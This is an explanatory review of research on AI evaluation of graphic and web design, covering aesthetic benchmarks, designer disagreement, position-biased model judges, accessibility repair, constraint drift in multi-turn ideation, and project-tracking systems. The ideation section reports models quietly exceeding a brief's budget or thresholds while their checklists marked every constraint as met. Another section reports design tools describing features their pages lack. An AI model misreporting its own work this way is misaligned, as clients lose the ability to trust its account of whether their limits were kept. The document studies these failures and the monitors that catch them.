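*Can Vision-Language Models Assess Graphic Design Aesthetics?* (An, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark called AesEval-Bench to test whether models can locate faults in professional graphic designs. The researchers moved elements or changed fonts and colours at random, and people decided whether each change had spoiled the design. The models answered questions about twelve qualities, such as balance, contrast and legibility.

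GPT-5 did best on all three main tasks. It was right 72.5% of the time about whether a design had a given flaw, and 69.9% of the time when choosing the flawed region from four options. When it had to draw a box around the flawed region, the average overlap with the correct box was below 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match. The models received a file describing the layout, so they did not have to work out every position from the image. Models that reason at length before answering had no clear advantage.

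GPT-5's 72.5% may be lower than the score a checker would get by always answering "no flaw". An and colleagues trained one version of a small Qwen model only on flawed designs, and it scored 20.7% on the same question. If that model called every design flawed, then "flawed" was the correct answer only about a fifth of the time, and always answering "no flaw" would score about 79%.

Training on 30,000 examples of sound and flawed designs made the small Qwen model better at location. Its overlap rose from 0.05 to 0.22, slightly above GPT-5's. The examples included explanations that tied each quality to coordinates in the design. Without those explanations, the overlap reached only 0.08.

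### The quality of generated pages

In the last AUV-Bench task, models designed pages from scratch. They received the text and images from an existing page and a written description of it, but no picture of the original. GPT-5.4 scored the results on the same eight qualities as before. Its scores for the original pages had been on average 0.81 points higher than the designers', so Deng and colleagues adjusted its scores to match the designers' scale.

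The seven frontier models averaged between 2.78 and 3.18 out of 5 after this adjustment. Deng and colleagues call this moderate quality, which is fair for the average page, but the adjustment makes excellent pages hard to identify. It replaces each GPT-5.4 score with roughly the average rating that designers gave to pages with that score. Because GPT-5.4's scores match designers' ratings only moderately, even a page with a perfect GPT-5.4 score ends up nearer the middle of the scale. Pages that failed to load counted as zero, which may also have lowered some averages.

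A second measure compared pairs of pages, and Kimi-K3 won 79.5% of its comparisons. This looks much better than 3.18 out of 5 partly because its opponents included five small models that made very poor pages. In a later test against only the other six frontier models, it won 65.9%.

That later test let the models write and edit their pages repeatedly in Claude Code, but this did not reliably make the pages look better. Average scores ranged from 3.03 to 3.13, and four of the seven models scored slightly lower than they had without Claude Code. Doubao improved most, from 2.78 to 3.06, possibly because fewer of its pages failed.

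Users in *Generative UI* still preferred generated pages to plain text, formatted chatbot answers and the top Google result for the same request. Only websites that human experts built for the request did better.

### How much designers disagree

Designers often disagree about style, so anyone building an automatic judge of it has to choose whose taste it should match. In *DesignPref*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) asked 20 professional designers to compare the same 600 pairs of mobile screens, designed by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, two designers chose the same screen 62.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

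The 62.4% agreement between designers limits how accurate a judge can be if it gives everyone the same answer. Even if it always picked the screen that most designers preferred, it would agree with an individual designer at most about 75% of the time. This is because two designers picked at random will agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²) if three-quarters of designers prefer one screen in each pair. The limit is lower if opinion is more lopsided on some pairs and more evenly divided on others.

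Agreement was 72% for forms but only 54% to 57% for login screens, media players and a few other types of screen. To learn why designers disagreed, Peng and colleagues collected written reasons for 106 closely contested pairs. The designers differed in taste or purpose. Some preferred sparse screens and others dense ones, and they also split over light or dark colours, decorative pictures or a plain layout, and one prominent button or a wider choice of actions.

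Peng and colleagues suggest training judges on individual designers' preferences. These judges predicted a designer's choices better than judges trained on everyone's answers, even with one-twentieth as many examples. A tool for a single design studio could use the same approach.

### Judges that favour a position

*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) studied the preferences of two groups of five professional designers for posters, logos, social media posts and other images from four image generators. For each prompt, a designer compared the four images in all six possible pairs, choosing the better image in each, and software turned the choices into a ranking. The study covered nine criteria, each with 80 prompts. Designers agreed most about whether an image contained the requested text, and least about whether its colours were harmonious. They split three to two on almost half of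 the comparisons.

Six open vision-language models matched the designers' majority in 50.9% to 53.9% of comparisons, barely better than guessing. Three models built to score images did about the same, at 49.9% to 54.3%. The models were fairly small, with at most about 33 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the frontier models in AUV-Bench.

Zhu and colleagues compare these figures with 74.1% for a single designer, but that number is too high. Each designer's own vote counts towards the majority, so five people tossing coins would score 68.75%. Comparing each designer only with the other four gives about 60%, if a two-to-two tie counts as half a match. A small model that they trained on the designers' choices reached 61.1%, so it may already agree with the panel about as well as another designer would.

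They also showed the vision-language models every pair twice, swapping the images the second time. A consistent judge would choose the same image both times, but the models chose the same position in 44% to 87% of pairs. Random guessing would produce a rate of 50%, so 44% could be indecision, but 87% is clearly a bias towards one position. If a correction agent always showed such a biased model the old version before the new one, the order would decide most of the verdicts.

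Larger models were not necessarily better judges. As the Qwen models grew from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, the share of pairs in which they chose by position fell from 77.5% to 46.3%, but their agreement with designers stayed at about 53%. Agreement rose to between 55% and 66% when Zhu and colleagues counted only the pairs in which a judge chose the same image both times. Asking twice and discarding contradictory answers is therefore a simple precaution, and Shan and colleagues' room designer already does something similar.

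The designers also marked hallucinations in images for 160 prompts. A "major" hallucination was unrelated to the prompt, while a "minor" one changed something the prompt asked for. Agreement was very low, at 0.141 in one group and 0.165 in the other, where 0 means chance agreement. One designer found major hallucinations in 3% of images and another in 26%. A checker trained on one person's labels could therefore seem far too strict or too lenient to someone else.

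### Whether critiques and explanations improve the page

*UXBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested critiques by having another agent act on them. Eight models explored 41 small websites by clicking, typing and switching to a mobile view. They could not stop until they had tried enough of the controls. Each model then reported the problems it had found, and Claude Code edited the site based on that report. GPT-5.4-Mini scored the results from 1 to 5 on seven aspects of usability.

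The average score rose from 3.27 to between 3.41 and 3.49, depending on which model wrote the report. That is equivalent to a gain of 1 to 1.5 points on just one of the seven aspects. The largest gains were in how clearly a site responded to the user's actions and how easy it was to scan.

In the main comparison, Claude Code never edited the sites without a report, so part of even this small gain may not come from the critiques. GPT-5.4-Mini was also one of the eight critics, so some of the repairs it scored were based on its own reports. Six people with design experience rated the repaired sites without knowing which model had written each report, and gave the best ratings to repairs based on reports from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their ratings help rank the critics, but unlike the blind comparison of slides before and after correction, they don't show that the repairs made the sites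 better.

A tool's explanation of its own design is not reliable evidence. It might list "accessible contrast ratios and keyboard-navigable tabs" that the page lacks. Imteyaz and colleagues had two people check every concrete statement of this kind against the finished page. A statement scored 1 if the page fully implemented it, 0.5 if partly, and 0 if not at all. The average was 0.75 overall and 0.66 on tasks that mainly involved interaction, such as booking a table.

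Imteyaz and colleagues summarise this by saying that a quarter of the stated reasoning is not implemented. Because partly implemented statements count as half, the share of statements not implemented at all could be smaller than a quarter.

An accurate explanation did not guarantee a good page. Claude's explanations were the most accurate, at 0.87, but its pages met only 54% of the design principles that the tasks called for. ChatGPT scored 0.80 for accuracy, and its pages met 73% of the principles. On interactive tasks, four of the five tools met at most 6% of the principles, which included showing users what the system is doing and helping them recover from mistakes. A screenshot would not reveal many of these faults, so a checker has to use the page as a visitor would.

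### Accessibility has clearer tests

Accessibility, meaning how well people with disabilities can use a page, overlaps with visual style but has published standards. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines require a contrast of at least 4.5 to 1 between ordinary text and its background. To calculate this ratio, a program measures the brightness of the two colours on a scale from 0 to 1, adds 0.05 to each, and divides the larger result by the smaller.

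Medium grey text (colour code #999999) on a white background has a contrast ratio of 2.85, which fails the contrast check. Darkening the text to #767676 raises the ratio to 4.54, which passes. The check requires no aesthetic judgment, and the reviser can calculate how much darker the text needs to be.

*A11YRepair* (2026) cites audits that found accessibility violations on more than 94% of high-traffic websites. It introduces a system that groups related violations by component, location in the code and the guideline they break. A language model can then fix each group together instead of making a separate, possibly conflicting change for each violation.

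Language models can also add accessibility violations while removing others. *LLM Based Web Accessibility Repair* (2026) reports an overall improvement, but many violations remained. The repair agent also sometimes introduced new ones, including empty labels and invalid ARIA attributes (code that tells screen readers what an element does). Rerunning the same tests can expose these new mistakes before the page reaches a user.

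Such tests can't judge meaning. *AccessGuru* (2025) notes that rule-based tools fail to detect semantic violations, where the code has the required form but its content is unhelpful. For example, a program can confirm that a photo of a restaurant's menu has a text description for blind visitors. If the description is just "picture", the page may pass, but they still won't know what the restaurant serves.

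## Design briefs whose constraints are dropped during idea generation

Many design projects start with a conversation that develops an idea before anyone draws it. Suppose a client wants a bedside lamp with at most six parts that costs under £30 to make. The model suggests a folded shade on a plain base. The client asks for something more distinctive, then for a better dimmer, and the model adds parts each time. The final proposal describes an attractive lamp with nine parts that would cost £45 to make. The client never agreed to change the limits, but may not notice that the proposal exceeds them because it reads well.

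In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) measured how often LLMs drop a brief's constraints while generating ideas. The 38 briefs were for scientific studies, but they resemble design briefs in that each has an objective, five to eight hard constraints, success criteria, some plausible directions and a few "banned moves". The 234 hard constraints include budgets, minimum sample sizes, required methods, permitted data sources and prohibitions. Only 104 contain a number that a program could test, so checking most of them requires a person or model to interpret the proposal.

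### How the conversations worked

Seven models worked on every brief twice in each of four kinds of conversation. In the first, the model wrote a complete proposal in one turn. In the second, it had six turns, but the user wrote only "Continue" between the first and the last. In the third, the user asked for improvements in those turns, such as a more novel idea or an extra component. The fourth added two pauses in which the model had to review the brief.

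The model's standing instructions were to prefer simple designs, refuse any change that would break a hard constraint, and end every answer with a checklist of the constraints. The user never asked the model to break a constraint, so a model could have satisfied both the user and the brief.

After each of the first five turns, Kruthof copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy to restate the objective, constraints and banned moves. The answer stayed in the copy, so it could not act as a reminder in the main conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged the final proposals. A score of 4 meant the proposal fully respected every constraint, 3 that it stretched one, and 2 or less that it clearly broke at least one.

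### One brief turn by turn

The research question in one brief was whether vaccine hesitancy in US counties predicts the peak of measles outbreaks. One hard constraint was to exclude counties with fewer than 10,000 residents. The table shows what happened to that threshold during a conversation with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

| Turn | User's request | Minimum in the proposal's checklist | Minimum when asked to restate the brief |
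|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Propose an idea | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | Make it more novel and publishable | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | Show a clearer mechanism | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 4 | Add a component that makes the evidence harder to criticise | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | Tighten the causal story | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 6 | Write the final proposal | 1,000 | Not asked |

Between turns 2 and 5 the model added several statistical methods, including a permutation test and a comparison of counties before and after an event, but it kept the wrong minimum, and the final checklist marked it as met. The brief had also banned expanding the study to influenza vaccine hesitancy. The final proposal used flu vaccination coverage as a comparison, which the judge thought came close to breaking the ban.

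Opus gave the proposal an overall score of 3 and called the population limit "ambiguously handled". When it checked the constraints one at a time, it marked the same limit as violated. A program comparing the two numbers would also have caught the mistake.

The wrong number appeared in the first turn and remained through five rounds of improvement, so this conversation doesn't show that requests for improvement can cause errors. Flash-Lite's results across all the briefs are better evidence that they can. The share of its proposals that stretched or broke a constraint rose from 42.1% after the first turn to 78.9% after the second, when the user first asked for more novelty, and reached 86.8% after the fifth. GPT-5.4 received the same requests, and its share never exceeded 21.1%.

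### How often the models broke constraints

Four people, including Kruthof, also checked a sample of 109 proposals, with three labelling each one. They did not know which model or kind of conversation had produced each proposal.

| Conversation | Judged to stretch or break a constraint (model judges) | Contained a clearly broken constraint (people) |
|---|---|---|
| One turn | 33.2% | 2 of 26 (7.7%) |
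| Six turns, "Continue" | 31.3% | 3 of 14 (21.4%) |
| Six turns, requests for improvement | 53.2% | 15 of 41 (36.6%) |
| Same requests, with pauses | 46.6% | 10 of 28 (35.7%) |

The model judges' figures suggest that requests for improvement do more harm than conversation length. But a third of the proposals fell short after a single turn, so the requests account for about 20 of the 53 percentage points. The human labels suggest the same, although the samples are small and the strictest set of labels recorded 86 violations while the most lenient recorded 15.

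The people were stricter than the model judges about outright violations. They found at least one violation in each of 30 proposals, but the judges gave only 5 of those proposals a score of 2 or less, possibly because the judges saw each model's closing checklist and the people did not. The checklist usually listed every constraint as met. A design tool could avoid this risk by hiding the generator's checklist from the checker.

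In conversations with requests for improvement, the proposals stretched or broke 25.7% of resource limits, the highest rate for any type of constraint, compared with 3.6% of prohibitions. The figure for resource limits is imprecise because the briefs contained only seven of them, but a higher rate than for prohibitions makes sense, since each extra component costs money and a banned method is easy to leave out.

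### Models could restate the constraints they broke

Forgetting does not explain the failures. After the fifth turn, the model restated at least 80% of the constraints and banned moves in every conversation where the restatement was not cut short. The brief was still in the conversation, and even the longest conversation filled only 6.3% of the model's context window. Restating the brief was mainly copying, so it was a different task from designing within it.

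Kruthof calls this pattern "knows but violates". With Opus as judge, it occurred in 7.9% of GPT-5.4's conversations with requests for improvement and in 93.4% of those with the open model Llama 3.3 70B. With GPT-5.4 as judge, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%. The name makes the results sound worse than they are, because it also covers constraints that were only stretched. Opus gave 91% of the cases it counted a score of 3, meaning that no constraint was clearly broken.

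The models rarely dropped a constraint without mentioning it. The judges checked the five commercial models' proposals one constraint at a time and found 282 cases where a proposal stretched or broke a constraint. In 257 of these, the final answer mentioned the constraint but departed from it without proposing a change to the brief. In 2, the answer admitted the departure. In the remaining 23, the answer left the constraint out, but 22 of these answers had hit a length limit and the other had no checklist.

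This result partly reflects the instruction to write a checklist. The checklists included 229 of the 282 constraints but marked 223 as met and none as unmet, so they gave no warning. Some of the 282 may not be real departures. When Opus reviewed 50 of them again from the final answers alone, it confirmed 6, rejected 19 and could not decide on 25. Many of the undecided cases were claims that nobody could check, such as a budget marked as met with no breakdown of costs. A client could reasonably ask for that breakdown before accepting the design.

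### What a constraint monitor changed

Kruthof then added a constraint monitor that ran during the conversation. After each of the first five turns, GPT-5.4-mini compared the proposal with every hard constraint. If it found a clear violation, the next turn began with a warning that named the constraint. The table shows the four models that had most often broken or stretched constraints.

| Model | Fell short without monitor | Fell short with monitor | Mean score without monitor | Mean score with monitor |
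|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 97.4% | 2.42 | 2.89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4% | 89.2% | 2.71 | 2.95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 50.0% | 3.24 | 3.50 |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 57.9% | 3.43 | 3.42 |

Only Flash-Lite's fall in the share of failures is too large to be explained by chance. The mean scores are more encouraging, because Sonnet and Llama also improved. The monitor may have turned some broken constraints into stretched ones, which the percentages would not show. But each model worked on each brief only once with the monitor, and Kruthof did not test whether these gains in the mean could be due to chance.

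The monitor's warnings may not have been very accurate. From its second check onwards, it flagged 35% of constraints as unmet (1,323 of 3,744). In the same models' final proposals from unmonitored conversations, Opus found only 6% to 15% unmet. Opus was more lenient than the human raters, so the true share was probably higher, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the monitor often flagged constraints that had been met.

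The pauses for reflection did not work reliably either. They reduced Qwen's share of failures from 55.4% to 36.0% but left Llama's almost unchanged, at 92.1%.

### Carrying decisions across a whole project

A conversation about one proposal is short enough for the model to reread. A full project may need product views, a specification, a video and a set of slides, all showing the same product. Ren, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Design Anything, Design at Scale*, describe a system that keeps the brief and the design decisions in a record outside the model. The record has three parts:

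- The task contract lists the deliverables, constraints, decisions and open questions. It also notes whether each decision came from the user or the model.
- The workflow graph is a network of steps, each of which produces an output such as an image or a document. A link between two steps passes the output of one to the other.
- The execution records show which steps have run and whether they succeeded.

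The model also has to link every deliverable to the steps that produce it. One brief required 24 outputs for a pair of AI glasses and a charging case. The model drew three possible directions, chose one called Continuum, and fed that picture into 18 later steps, which produced 16 design boards, a video and the slides. Without those links, each step would have recreated the glasses from a written description, introducing small differences. A model judge recognised the same product in 16 of 18 pairs of images. The system delivered all 24 outputs but failed one of the seven constraints.

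When the model stops working, an ordinary program checks the list of deliverables. It counts a deliverable as finished only if steps are linked to it, those steps have run, and the outputs are of the right kind and number. If anything is missing, the program starts another turn and gives the model the missing items and the reasons they were marked as missing. The project ends successfully only when nothing is missing, running or waiting for an answer. The program also stops after repeated turns without progress.

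This loop can check that six pictures exist, but not that they show the right thing. One brief asked for an animation in which two otters accidentally swap matching suitcases. A version from Design Anything received credit for all 14 outputs even though the otters still had each other's suitcases in the final scene.

### Constraint satisfaction on 228 projects

Ren and colleagues tested the system on 228 tasks from 19 fields of design, each asking for 6, 14 or 24 outputs. They compared it with two other design agents, OpenDesign and JarvisHub, and with OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Both systems in each comparison used the same language model. A constraint counted as satisfied only if it held in every output it applied to.

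| System | Language model | All tasks | 6 outputs | 24 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design Anything | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.0% | 86.4% | 85.7% |
| OpenDesign | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 69.6% | 70.6% | 60.6% |
| JarvisHub | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 68.0% | 76.3% | 54.4% |
| Design Anything | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 97.4% | 91.9% |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.1% | 85.1% | 68.9% |

Codex did worse on large projects mainly because each constraint had to hold in more files. Codex met a constraint in 87.3% of the relevant files on the smallest projects and 86.1% on the largest, but the average number of files per constraint rose from 2.3 to 5.9. Missing a constraint in one file fails the whole constraint, as when a product's name has to appear on six boards and is left off one.

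The test covers only constraints that involve wording, such as names and dimensions. The evaluator transcribes the text in each file and looks for an exact match. A picture labelled with the right width passes even if the product in it has the wrong proportions, and an accurate picture without the label fails. This probably favours a system that keeps the exact wording in the model's context.

As a check that does not depend on text matching, twelve professional designers compared complete sets of outputs without knowing which system had made them. They chose Design Anything over OpenDesign in 82% of judgments and over Codex in 70%. They preferred it to JarvisHub by 51% to 37%, with the rest tied. JarvisHub satisfied slightly fewer constraints than OpenDesign but did much better with the designers, so they must have cared about other things too.

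Much of the full system's benefit came from making the model continue. Ren and colleagues compared the full system with two reduced versions that had no contract, planning tools or delivery loop, using 19 projects with 24 outputs each.

| Version | Outputs delivered | Constraints satisfied | Language model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends when the model stops | 73.9% | 57.5% | $0.48 |
| Tells the model to keep working | 96.9% | 75.3% | $1.30 |
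| Full system | 96.1% | 90.4% | $0.43 |

Sending the model a fixed message to keep working accounted for 18 of the 33 points gained in constraint satisfaction. The other 15 points could be due to chance (p = 0.063), although the full system did better on six tasks and worse on one. The full system more clearly reduced cost, because it identified what was missing, while the model that was just told to continue kept remaking finished work.

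Keeping a record may matter more here than in Kruthof's short conversations. On projects with 24 outputs, the DeepSeek version typically read about nine million tokens over the whole job, and the system summarised older material when it approached the model's limit. The contract keeps dimensions that a summary can lose.

### The case for leaving some errors alone

Everything so far treats a departure from the brief as a fault. Two groups of researchers give reasons to be less strict.

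A mistake can suggest an idea nobody would have asked for. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which designers used AI errors as unexpected material or found that the surprise made them reflect. In their own experiment, ten novice designers used ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to produce 96 office chair designs, which the researchers compared with 105 entries from the Red Dot design contest. The experiment did not test whether AI errors led to new ideas or reflection.

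The contest chairs varied more, differing from one another by about a fifth more in both shape and colour, as measured by an image model. Their descriptions also had a higher proportion of words not found in the other collection (78.2% against 67.4%). The word measure is weak because the collections share 86 words, so whichever has the larger vocabulary scores higher. The comparison is also between contest entries from many designers and quick work by ten novices.

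If the finding is right, it weakens the case for keeping errors, because errors that make a design more conventional are unlikely to give anyone a new idea. One participant wanted a soft, cosy chair inspired by a cloud. ChatGPT ignored the brief and described a clichéd design, a sleek, minimalist chair suited to a technology office, apparently because it associated "cloud" with computing.

The second reason is that the brief may be unfinished. In *DesignerlyLoop*, Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025) argue that designers work out what they want by making and questioning things, while language models treat each request as a complete specification. On this view, a correction agent that enforces the first brief may hold the project to an aim the designer no longer has. One of the eight designers interviewed for the paper complained that changing a single assumption meant accepting the model's whole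 line of reasoning or starting again.

Wang and colleagues built a tool with one canvas for the designer's goals and another for the model's reasoning. The designer can rearrange both. Twenty designers used both the tool and a simpler diagram tool with the same language model. Experts rated the designs made with the new tool as more useful and of higher quality. The designers rated their own results as more novel, but the paper reports no such gain in the experts' ratings.

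These results support letting designers inspect and change the model's reasoning. They do not show that a fixed brief is a poor standard, because designers could revise their ideas in both tools and neither tool enforced a brief. The interviews are better evidence that designers' intentions change, but the group interviewed was small.

### Separating firm constraints from open choices

A tool can treat some lines of a brief as more binding than others. The lamp's £30 limit may be firm while its shape is open, and a checker can enforce the limit while allowing the shape to change. Design Anything already stores constraints, decisions and open questions separately. Kruthof's briefs likewise distinguish hard constraints from plausible directions that the model can ignore.

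The separation also answers part of Wang and colleagues' objection, because a client who decides that a better lamp is worth £45 can change the limit. But in Kruthof's conversations, the models almost never gave the client that choice. They wrote a different proposal and marked the old constraint as met.

Sorting constraints is harder at the start of a project, when clients may not know which limits they would give up. Ren and colleagues' experiments cannot show how well their system handles this, because the client was a script that answered open questions by stating that the brief was complete. In the version where a run ended when the model stopped, six runs delivered less than half the work, and three of those had stopped to ask for approval of a direction or an expensive next stage. Ren and colleagues counted these runs as incomplete, but a real client might have welcomed the question.

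Even when a brief is well sorted, correction might make designs more alike, because a checker could push every draft towards the same safe solution. Neither Kruthof nor Ren and colleagues compared the variety of designs with and without correction. *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (2025) studied a related question outside design, applying three methods of reducing hallucination, including chain-of-verification, to language models. The methods had opposite effects on divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different ideas, although the researchers had expected all three to suppress creativity. The ability to find a correct solution held steady.

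The effect on variety therefore seems to depend on the method. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) reports that divergent thinking and factual reasoning are not separable in a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, but a correction agent that only checks and revises drafts leaves those weights unchanged. To test the effect directly in design, researchers could run the same brief many times with and without the correction agent, then measure how much the designs that meet the firm constraints differ from one another. They would need to exclude the other designs, because a set of lamps can look more varied simply when half of them are over budget.
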